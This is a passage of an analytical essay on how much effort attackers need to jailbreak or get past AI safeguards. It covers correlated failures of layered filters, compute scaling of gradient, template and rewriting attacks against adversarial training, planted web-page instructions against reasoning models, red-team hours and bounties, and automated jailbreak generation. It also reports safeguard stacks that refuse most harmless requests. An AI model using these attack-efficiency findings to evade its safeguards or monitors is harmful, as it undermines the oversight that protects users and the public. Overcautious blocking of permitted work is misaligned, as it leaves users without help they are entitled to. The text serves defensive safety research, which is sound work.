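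Between these extremes, the chance that two layers both fail on the same input is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If both have failure rate p, this is p² + ρp(1−p), which is never less than ρp when ρ is positive. The second layer therefore multiplies a blind attacker's work by at most 1/ρ, however rarely it fails. Two independent layers that each fail 1 time in 1,000 would fail together once in a million attempts. With a correlation of only 0.1, they fail together about once in 10,000.

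Long before AI safeguards existed, Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this experiment along with newer results on AI models. In one study of programs written by 12 models, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Another study found that more capable models make more correlated errors.

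Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested layers that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One layer was a list of 174 fixed rules, and the others were AI models acting as judges. On 560 actions that the layers should have blocked, two pairs compared as follows:

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
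|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Combining the rules with one judge came close to multiplying the attacker's work, while adding a second judge helped much less. Yang measures this by the number of independent layers that would miss as many actions. If asking a human to review an action counts as a miss, four judges were equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers. An attacker drawing dangerous actions at random from Yang's collection would need about 29 tries to get one past all four judges, compared with about 3,600 if the judges failed independently.

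A layer can fail independently of the others and still be easy to beat. Nobody in Yang's test was trying to beat the layers, but an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them covered. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection from a field they weren't designed for.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers to test seven safeguards, separately and together, on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Across 100 harmful requests, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards. One safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful content, cut this to 3%, and all seven together cut it to 2%. A different kind of attack got past the separate model 19% of the time.

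The other six safeguards combined let 57% of attacks through, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted the requests on which all six failed when attacked separately, and that count implied that 47% of attacks would get through the combination. Testing the layers separately therefore made the combination look safer than it was, even after accounting for failures on the same requests.

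Some requests are easier than others to get answered, whatever protects the model. These differences in difficulty explained 71% of the correlation between the six safeguards, so the safeguards did not necessarily share a flaw. Two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model agreed about as closely as any two safeguards did. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, difficulty explained only 34% of the correlation, so the share depends on the model.

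A company can't keep adding layers to make up for the correlation between them, because each layer may also block harmless messages. The Vicuna model refused 8% of one set of harmless requests when unprotected and 83% with the full stack. On a second set, of 400 requests, refusals rose from 16% to 99.5%.

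## Computation: what attackers must spend when defenders spend more

Extra layers of defense also block some harmless messages, so a company may prefer to use more computation to make the model itself harder to attack. Attackers can respond by using more computation too. Researchers have compared the computation each side uses by counting floating-point operations.

### How attack success grows with computation

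The largest study of this kind is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers attacked ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers, like the chatbot's filter, for six yes-or-no tasks, including recognising spam, telling whether a film review is positive, and telling which of two words is longer. An attack succeeded if the model got the original input right but got it wrong when a short string of tokens was added.

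The comparison covered three attacks: random strings, a black-box search, and a white-box search guided by the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output. The gradient attack was the main test.

Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no difference.

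More computation helped attackers far more predictably. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on each input, the odds of success follow roughly

ρ/(1 − ρ) = Bκ^a,

where B and a are constants for a given model, task and attack. Suppose a = 1 and the attack succeeds on 1% of inputs. Raising that to 50% takes 99 times as much computation, and going from 50% to 99% takes another factor of 99. With a = 2, each of these steps takes a factor of about 10.

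When success is rare, ρ is close to Bκ^a. A blind attacker doubles the chance of success by making twice as many tries, which corresponds to a = 1. A search that builds on its earlier steps could have a higher exponent. When success is common, the share of unbroken inputs falls as a power of κ, as it does under repeated sampling when inputs differ in difficulty.

A small *a* is better for the defender because extra computation then helps the attacker little. The next table shows how much *a* changed under the gradient attack with each tenfold increase in Pythia model size. R² is the share of the variation in *a* that model size accounts for.

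| Task | Change in a per tenfold increase in size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| More helpful of two replies | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| More harmless of two replies | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| Matching passwords | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Word length | +0.07 | 0.02 |

Only the first two tasks show a clear trend. On the Qwen models, the sign of the trend depended on both the task and the attack, and the evidence is weak because each fit used only four or five model sizes. None of these classifiers was trained against attacks.

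### What adversarial training buys

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against the gradient attack. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked inputs to a pool, and retrained on 1,000 inputs drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They also strengthened the attack from round to round, because the models soon resisted the original version almost completely.

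On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of adversarial training. Even a very small amount of training helped. On spam, an attack that used a millionth as much computation as pretraining (a model's first and longest stage of training) at first succeeded half the time. Howe and colleagues found that the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth as much computation as pretraining.

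To compare the two sides, they worked out how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after each amount of adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the points for each model lie near a line. If its slope is s, the attacker's computation A grows with the defender's computation D as

A ∝ D^s.

A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must double its compute too. Howe and colleagues plot the lines without listing their slopes, but every slope is below 1. At a slope of ½, for example, doubling the defender's compute raises the compute the attacker needs by 41%, and the defender must use four times as much compute to double the attacker's.

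This result was less favourable to defenders than FAR.AI's first one. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on the early experiments, Gleave (2024) described attackers' and defenders' computation as rising in proportion. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, an earlier version of the paper by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), found rough parity on some tasks and an advantage for attackers on others.

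The absolute amounts of compute matter as well as the slope. In the spam experiments, adversarial training used between about a ten-thousandth and a hundredth of the compute used for pretraining, while an attack on one input used between about a hundred-millionth and a millionth. Gleave called the difference "a big problem". But the defender trains once against all attackers, who must spend compute on every input they attack. If training takes a thousandth of pretraining compute, and an attack takes a ten-millionth and works 2% of the time, each success takes the attacker five millionths on average. After 200 successes, the attackers have together used as much compute as the defender.

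The slope also gets worse for the defender when the attack differs from the one used in training. Training against the gradient attack protected models well against the weaker black-box search. It also protected larger models well, and smaller models less well, when the attacker's string was near the end of the input instead of at the very end. It did not reliably protect any model when the string was at the start.

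### Why larger models might favour the defender

For any one model, the balance shifts towards attackers as both sides use more compute. But Howe and colleagues found that larger models were harder to attack when both attack and defence compute were measured as fractions of pretraining compute. For the same fraction used on defence, attackers needed a larger fraction to attack a larger model. If that trend continued, attacking one input would eventually take more compute than the adversarial training.

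The shift is not just the higher price of running a larger model. All the Pythia models read the same 300 billion tokens in pretraining, so running one of them costs the same fraction of its pretraining whatever its size. An attacker who has to spend a larger fraction is therefore taking more steps. (Companies usually train larger models on more text, which makes each step a smaller fraction of pretraining and would work against the defender.)

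To close the gap in the example above, the attacker's computation would have to rise 10,000-fold relative to the defender's. If this ratio rose tenfold with each tenfold increase in model size, models would need to be 10,000 times larger than those in the study. If the ratio only doubled each time, models would need about 13 tenfold increases in size, and nobody could build models that large. Either way, the prediction extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes that attackers never find a better method.

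### From defence spending to failure rate

The slope s relates the attacker's spending to the defender's spending and does not involve p. Relating s to p would require knowing how quickly adversarial training lowers p.

Suppose s = ½ and the defender wants to cut the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion. If p falls in proportion to 1/D, the defender needs a million times as much computation and the attacker needs 1,000 times as much, so the attacker's computation grows exponentially with the surprise of a failure. If p instead falls exponentially with D, the defender needs three times as much computation and the attacker needs 1.7 times as much, which is slower than the linear growth Kirchner predicted. The same measured slope is compatible with both relationships between p and D.

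Howe and colleagues could not have told these cases apart, because they checked ordinary performance on 500 inputs at a time. Even a perfect score on 500 inputs shows only that p is probably below 0.6%. As far as a test of that size can show, accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same or improved during adversarial training. The computation attackers needed rose a great deal with little visible change in p.

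Among the untrained classifiers, the error rate on ordinary film reviews fell from 13.9% for the smallest Pythia model to 4.5% for the largest, and the error rate on the word-length task fell from 12.4% to 4.0%. Ordinary failures became about three times rarer on both tasks. On film reviews, the gradient attack nearly always succeeded against the smallest model and usually failed against the largest, but on word length it did about as well against both. The same fall in p can therefore accompany very different changes in attacker effort, although these failure rates are far higher than those of a good filter.

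### Risk as a function of computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured attacks on models that write replies. They gave attackers between one and ten queries for each of 200 harmful requests. For each query budget, they recorded the share of requests on which the attack succeeded and the average computation used per request. They plotted the share against the computation to get a *risk-compute curve*, which they summarize mainly by the computation at which the share first reaches 50%.

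Besides the gradient attack, they used a rewriting attack, in which a second language model revises the request after each reply, and a template attack, which puts the request into ready-made wordings. The next table shows the computation needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations. The share of requests broken after ten queries is in brackets. "Never" means the attack did not reach 50% within ten queries.

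| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, pretraining only | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 after example conversations | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52 (50%) |
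| Tulu 3 after preference training | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 after training on checkable tasks | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate rises 20-fold for the gradient attack and 2.8-fold for the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives strong protection against attacks that need a lot of compute and little protection against those that need less. Since an attacker can choose the template attack, the 2.8-fold increase matters more to a defender.

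### How much of the increase is price

Most of the 20-fold increase comes from the extra computation a larger model needs at each step. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL operations, and each step of the gradient attack takes about as much computation as 131 such runs. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes up to 15 times as many operations. The remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from extra steps.

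The true factor is probably somewhat higher, perhaps close to 2. Each step also includes a call to a judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that classifies the reply as harmful or not, and this call takes the same amount of computation whichever model is attacked. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested budgets of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 queries, so the whole difference in steps may be between one query and two.

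The success rates after ten queries don't depend on price, and they show that the largest model was somewhat more resistant than the smallest. The gradient attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 73% to the largest. The template attack succeeded on 99% to the smallest and 94% to the largest.

In the template attack, the target writes only one reply per step, so the judge accounts for much of the computation and the target's size affects the total less. The absolute figures are hard to reconcile. The study gives the judge's input as about 2,000 tokens, so a single call would take about 32 trillion operations, but the table lists only 8.2 trillion for the entire attack on the smallest model. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the totals.

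An attacker who uses gradients has to run the model and pay for all the computation, which grows with the model's size. When an attacker sends templates to a hosted chatbot, the company runs the model and the attacker pays whatever the company charges.

All these figures are upper limits, because a better attack could need less computation. In *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) divided the attacker's computing budget between improving a prompt and sampling more replies to it. Most attacks in the literature use nearly all of the budget on the prompt and then look at one reply. On Llama 3.1 8B, moving some of the budget to sampling reduced the computation needed for the same success by a factor of 137 for the gradient attack and 2.7 for the rewriting attack. The 137-fold reduction is much larger than the 20-fold increase that Ehghaghi and colleagues found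 between model sizes, and it required no new way of finding prompts.

Beyer and colleagues also found that most methods for improving prompts had surprisingly little effect on how harmful the replies were. The best way to divide computation between improving the prompt and sampling replies depends on the target. A vulnerable model may give a harmful reply after very little work on the prompt, while a robust one needs a lot of work before sampling is worthwhile.

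### Training that made attacks cheaper

Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. It was hardest to attack after the first stage, in which it learned from example conversations. The next stage taught it to prefer some replies to others, and the last rewarded it for correct answers to tasks that a program can check. Between the first stage and the last, the computation the template attack needed to reach 50% success fell by half, and the share of requests it broke within ten queries rose from 50% to 90%.

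Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that rewards for correct answers may have made careful refusals less of a priority. Neither stage was mainly about safety. A company that tested its model after the first stage and released it after the last would have overestimated how much computation an attacker would need.

The safety-trained version of Qwen3 was meant to be safer, but the gradient attack broke it more easily than the original. That attack never reached 50% success on the original, but reached it on the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations. Its success rate after ten queries was also higher, at 67% compared with 36%. The safety-trained version did slightly better than the original against templates. It also did better overall against the rewriting attack, which succeeded on 75% of requests instead of 98%, although the original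 was slightly harder to break when the attacker used little computation.

The extra training used attacks written in ordinary language, while the gradient attack produces strings that nobody would write. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the result to this mismatch. The study did not measure p, but if the training also made failures rarer among ordinary users, as its developers presumably intended, then p and the computation needed for the gradient attack fell together.

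The safety-trained model was also better protected on some subjects than others. The template attack needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% on harassment requests as on cybercrime requests.

### Computation spent on each reply

Defenders can also use more computation when the model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before replying, and developers can make them write more steps. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, without training either model against the attacks.

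In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker used to push for a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another, the model looked up facts on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions. The researchers varied how much the model reasoned and the resources the attacker had. Depending on the attack, the resource was the length of the prompt or the number of attempts, search steps or planted instructions.

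More reasoning lowered the attacker's success rate in most of these tests, and in many it approached zero. In a few, the rate rose at first, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning before it can follow the attacker's instructions.

For harmful requests, however, more reasoning did not reduce the attacker's success rate. The attacker could often find a wording for which answering did not clearly break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge who reaches better verdicts with more time but can't repair a badly written law. Extra reasoning helps a model apply clear rules to unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't supply the rules or teach the model to distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads.

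A company pays for adversarial training once, however many messages it receives, but pays for longer reasoning on every message. If ordinary users send 10 million messages a day and attackers send 1,000, doubling the reasoning for everyone doubles the reasoning cost of 10 million harmless replies. Longer reasoning usually improves those replies, so a company might buy it anyway and get the protection at no extra cost.

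Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues devised an attack meant to shorten the model's reasoning, so that it would use less computation than the defender had budgeted.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) confirmed the benefit of more reasoning on smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But they pointed out that the earlier experiments assumed attackers could not see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

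One way this could happen is that each extra reasoning step gives the model another chance to write something harmful. If each token of reasoning had a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing what the attacker wants, 1,000 tokens would reveal it about 1% of the time and 10,000 tokens about 10% of the time, even if the final reply were a refusal. Visible reasoning also gives attackers feedback, and Kaneko and Baldwin found that adaptive attackers who could see it needed far fewer queries. Hiding the reasoning only partly helps, according to Wu and Xiang, because some attacks extract it and models that use tools can act on it before they reply.

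*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes an explanation for when extra reasoning helps: a model can apply its safety instructions to an attacked input only if the parts of that input resemble its training data. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar, so models that are already robust should gain the most from extra reasoning. The experiments, which included white-box attacks on images, supported this. Less robust models also gained when the researchers limited the attack to smaller changes, which kept the inputs closer to the training data.

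If this is right, a company can't replace adversarial training with longer reasoning. The two work best together, so a slope measured for either one alone could understate the benefit of combining them.

### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

A more capable target is not always harder to attack. *Adversarial policies beat superhuman Go AIs* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed this with programs that play the board game Go. Strong human players hardly ever beat these programs, so losses were very rare under anything like the benign distribution, but other programs trained specifically to exploit them could win. Howe and colleagues cite the result as evidence that impressive capabilities do not guarantee robustness.

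For language models, the attacker's capability relative to the target's may be what matters. The rewriting attack offers a rough test of this, because Ehghaghi and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter attacking model throughout. The attacker was about 15 times as large as the smallest Qwen2.5 target and the same size as the largest. From the smallest target to the largest, success after ten queries fell only from 99% to 97%. The computation needed to reach 50% success rose 2.5-fold, again partly because a larger target takes more computation to run. Losing its size advantage therefore made very little difference to this attacker, though the result might be different for a target much larger than the attacker.

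Attackers can also develop an attack on a small model and use it on a larger one. Gradient attacks developed on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Most of that success came within the first few steps, and further computation added almost nothing. No amount of computation on the small model would have raised this attacker's success rate to 50%, so the risk-compute curve levels off in a way that a fitted power law would not show.

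These experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, while the companies that run the most capable systems add filters, monitoring and bans. In 2024 Gleave thought that attackers had a large advantage and that bigger models would not change this much, since they are harder to exploit but also more worth exploiting. By 2026 Gleave was less pessimistic. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about FAR.AI's ranking of developers' safeguards, describes Gleave as "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against misuse, and mentions the rise of reasoning in connection with the change. Costs in that ranking, by Timm and colleagues, vary a hundredfold, a wider range than model size produced in the experiments above.

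## Expert time: what red-team exercises have measured

A *red team* is a group of testers who attack a system on its owner's behalf. Some red teams record the hours they take, including time spent thinking of attacks and trying ideas that fail, which a count of computing operations leaves out. Hours are a rough unit, though, because one tester may do in an hour what takes another ten.

### Redwood's injury filter

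Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured attackers' time and the failure rate on the same system, the Redwood filter that Kirchner wrote about. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The filter, a small classifier, had to block any fourth sentence that introduced an injury, and it failed when it let one through.

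The researchers trained a baseline filter and then hired contractors to attack it. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples of their own, a language model reworded these to produce 12,514 more, and contractors then wrote another 4,904 with the help of a search tool. The researchers added each set in a separate round of adversarial training and removed the same number of ordinary examples, so every filter learned from 166,210 examples.

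To measure how long attackers using the tool took to find a failure, they randomly assigned each contractor a filter each day without saying which, then divided the time spent by the number of failures that other contractors confirmed. A smaller test compared attacks with and without the tool. To measure the failure rate, they labelled 100,033 new story snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

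| | Baseline filter | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per failure found, with the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Minutes per failure found, without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 sentences let through | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

Adversarial training doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure but made no visible difference to the failure rate. The filters from before and after the training missed the same number of injuries. Their estimated failure rates differ only because the researchers gave more weight to prompts for which a filter rejected most continuations. A filter from partway through the training missed three injuries.

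Much of the reliability came from the filters' strictness. They blocked any sentence they scored above about 0.2% for injury, and so rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. Readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would soon lose users.

### Minutes per nat

In *adversarial attacks and optimal control*, Kirchner calculated that the surprise rose from 3.6 nats (more exactly 3.7) for the story model without any filter to 10.8 nats after adversarial training. Nearly all of that increase came from the baseline filter, which raised the surprise to 10.4 nats. Adversarial training added only another 0.3, by the more exact estimates in the table.

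Nobody timed attacks on the story model without a filter, where an attacker could presumably get an injury in seconds. The linear argument can therefore be tested only on the last 0.3 nats of surprise, which adversarial training added. That training raised attackers' time from 13 minutes to 26. If time were proportional to surprise, it would have risen by 3%, to 13.4 minutes, and if it were proportional to 1/p, as for a blind attacker, it would have risen by 36%, to about 18 minutes.

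The failure rates are too uncertain to support many conclusions on their own. A filter that misses two injuries on average will miss three or more by chance about a third of the time. The researchers would have needed about 6 million snippets per filter to have an 80% chance of telling 3.0 failures per 100,000 from 2.2. At their estimate of about $10,000 per 30,000 snippets, labelling would have cost roughly $2 million per filter.

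But the two misses do rule out the possibility that the surprise doubled along with the attackers' time. For that to happen, the failure rate would have had to fall from 3 in 100,000 to about 1 in a billion. A filter that good would produce even one miss in only about 1 in 11,000 samples of this size, and the trained filter produced two. The attackers' time per nat of surprise therefore rose, from about 1.2 minutes to 2.4.

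This could happen because the contractors were free to write sentences that the story model would hardly ever produce. Training on such sentences removes failures that attackers find easily but that contribute almost nothing to p. Examples that beat the final filter worked nearly as well against the earlier filters, so training had apparently removed the easier failures without creating many new ones. Howe and colleagues later measured attacker effort in computation and also found that it rose greatly while ordinary accuracy showed little change.

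The doubling may overstate the improvement against a serious attacker. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implied a death. When the researchers attacked the filters themselves, they found failures that were more blatant, including one in about 40 minutes. But the failures that contractors found after adversarial training seemed somewhat milder than before, though this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per filter.

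Kirchner also said that searching with the tool was 1,000 times more effective than random sampling. That figure comes from comparing the $10,000 cost of finding a failure by labelling random snippets with the roughly $8 cost of 13 minutes of a contractor's time with the tool. A contractor without the tool needed 20 minutes, or about $12, so nearly all of the advantage came from looking for failures on purpose. The tool still mattered, because if attackers acquire it while the defender does adversarial training, the time they need to find a failure rises only from 20 minutes to 26.

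### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. Its red team looks for *universal jailbreaks*, which work on a range of harmful requests to the same model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. On requests about biological misuse, the older model took an expert 10 minutes to break and the newer one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

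AISI credits extra layers of safeguards, including better safety training, monitors that check conversations as they happen, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

The 10 minutes and the 7 hours measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the older model with a publicly known weakness but had to invent a new attack for the newer one. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else had spent discovering the weakness, so part of the 40-fold rise is the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. An attacker today does face that difference, but it would shrink as soon as someone published the new attack.

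AISI's comparison also uses only one search per model, whereas Redwood averaged over many. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the rise happened "between model generations", but AISI doesn't name the two models, and they may come from different developers.

AISI did not measure how often either model fails with ordinary users, but a rough calculation shows that the linear argument would fit badly. Suppose the older model failed once in 1,000 ordinary requests, a surprise of 6.9 nats. If each nat always took the same time, a 40-fold rise in expert time would require 276 nats, or a failure rate of about 1 in 10¹²⁰. No company could have achieved that in six months. For a blind attacker, a failure rate of 1 in 40,000 would explain the rise. More plausibly, the new safeguards made each nat take longer, as adversarial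 training did for Redwood's filter.

The improvement was also narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's results, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some monitors cover only one subject, and a company can be stricter about the most dangerous biology without annoying many users, because few people have an innocent reason to ask about it. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

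More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained less than 10% of the variation in their robustness in a public attack competition. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work developers put into safeguards.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Testers have since spent much longer on a single model without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Its testers sent more than 6,500 requests and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. A second contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be used as a weapon.

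If the chance of finding a universal jailbreak is the same in every hour, 74 hours without success gives 95% confidence only that the average search takes more than about 25 hours. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate after n tries without a failure. The 74 hours also don't show that Fable 5.1 is ten times as hard to break as the newer model AISI tested, because AISI's 7 hours ended in success and involved a different subject and different testers.

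The effort needed per break also depends on what counts as a break. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks, about one every 7 hours. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that Fable 5.1 had only answered requests that its policy permits. Four of the sessions ended in a working exploit, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. An attacker who only wants the exploit would count those four sessions as successes, an average of one every 18 or 19 hours. Anthropic didn't count them because it expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable 5.1's help.

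Similar disagreements arise over breaks that outsiders announce. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined a researcher's claim to have broken the earlier Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the others contained only public information.

These safeguards also hinder honest users, as Redwood's did. Anthropic set a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, so its filters still block some harmless cybersecurity work. They block less of it than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's do. Attackers could need more hours because a filter is better or simply because it is stricter, and it is impossible to tell which from the hours alone.

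OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports refusal rates instead of expert hours. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that gets through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would now need about 12 attempts on average instead of 2.4.

Results on these tests are a poor guide to expert time, because the tests are a collection of existing attacks and an expert would look for new ones. OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work on Astra. A developer that retrains on known attacks will do well on them, but new attacks could take no longer to find.

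### Bounties

Developers also buy attackers' time by offering prizes. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. To win, one prompt had to get answers to all five test questions in a new conversation without alerting the moderation system. OpenAI offered smaller awards for partial success. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026. Anthropic takes reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes.

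A prize gives a rough estimate of what a jailbreak costs, but it pays for less expert time than its size suggests. At $200 an hour, $25,000 would pay for 125 hours of an expert's time. But if ten equally good experts compete for a single prize, each can expect only $2,500, or 12.5 hours' pay, so they may give up long before any of them has worked 125 hours. An unclaimed prize is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak costs more than the prize, especially if an attacker could sell the jailbreak for more elsewhere or the rules exclude the easiest route.

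### When machines do the searching

Redwood's researchers tried to train a language model to attack their filter and had little success. Only people could judge whether a sentence described an injury, so the attacking model had no reliable signal to learn from. It often produced harmless sentences that the filter wrongly blocked, and its examples lacked variety.

Automated attackers are now routine, partly because developers can give them tasks that a program can check. Anthropic tests its models against an attacking model that has no safeguards. The attacker can call the target up to 400 times on each task and is notified when the safeguards block it. A program checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5. Gray Swan, a security company, ran its own automated attacker on Fable 5.1 and got useful answers to 2 of 200 questions, both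 from the 100 that have legitimate as well as harmful uses.

Machines can make far more attempts than people. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on three Anthropic models, covering 7,826 harmful requests. At one attempt a minute, a person would need about 3,300 hours to make 200,000 attempts, or nearly two years of full-time work. Checking the results also requires automation, and the study counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

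In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the automated attackers did no better than the human ones, though the two groups worked on different tasks. But in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert still has to invent such a technique, but doesn't have to repeat the work for each new target. If a program takes 200 expert hours to write and then breaks 50 successive versions of a model, each break takes an average of four expert hours, plus computing.

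Automated attacks weaken a defence that relies on frequent repair. Daily retraining can force a human attacker to start again each day, but an attacker with a program may only have to rerun it. In the SecPO experiments, a successful attack cost $34.90 on average even after the defensive training, which is less than most experts charge for an hour. A developer that reports only expert hours could therefore report rising hours while the price of an attack falls.

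### From hours to risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Clymer and colleagues' example, described earlier for its treatment of bans, relies on a red team's estimate of the effort an attacker needs. To calculate the risk, a developer also has to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist, and how much harm a successful attack would cause.

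A simple model shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose 1,000 people try to break a chatbot. Their patience follows an exponential distribution with an average of two hours, so about 63% give up within two hours and 8% are still trying after five. If everyone needs exactly H hours to find a jailbreak, the number who succeed is

1,000 × e^(−H/2).

But searches vary in length. If a searcher has the same chance of success in every hour, and the average search would take H hours, the number who succeed before giving up is

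1,000 × 2/(2 + H).

| Search time, H | Successes if everyone needs exactly H | Successes if H is only an average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 920 | 923 |
| 7 hours | 30 | 222 |
| 74 hours | practically none | 26 |

The 40-fold rise that AISI measured cuts the number of successful attackers 30-fold under one assumption and only about fourfold under the other. A safety case that treats the red team's average as a fixed requirement leaves out lucky attackers, as Lohn's formula for layered defences did. The number of extremely patient attackers also matters. A government or a criminal business might pay staff to search for months, and a handful of such groups could account for most of the risk even if the other 1,000 people gave up after an afternoon.

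How many succeed also depends on skill. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. If novices need ten times as long, 70 hours instead of 7, about 28 of the 1,000 succeed instead of 222. That helps the defender only as long as novices can't get the attack, or a program that finds attacks, from someone else.

If attackers share what they find, how long each one is willing to search hardly matters. The 1,000 people are prepared to spend about 2,000 hours together. Even if the average search takes 74 hours, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed, and by publishing the jailbreak that person could raise the number of successes from 26 to 1,000. The developer then has to repair the flaw before many people use it. A red team that spends 74 hours has also searched far less than these attackers will. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating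 Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises this as a general objection to relying on adversarial training, because users may put more resources into finding a failure than the red team did.

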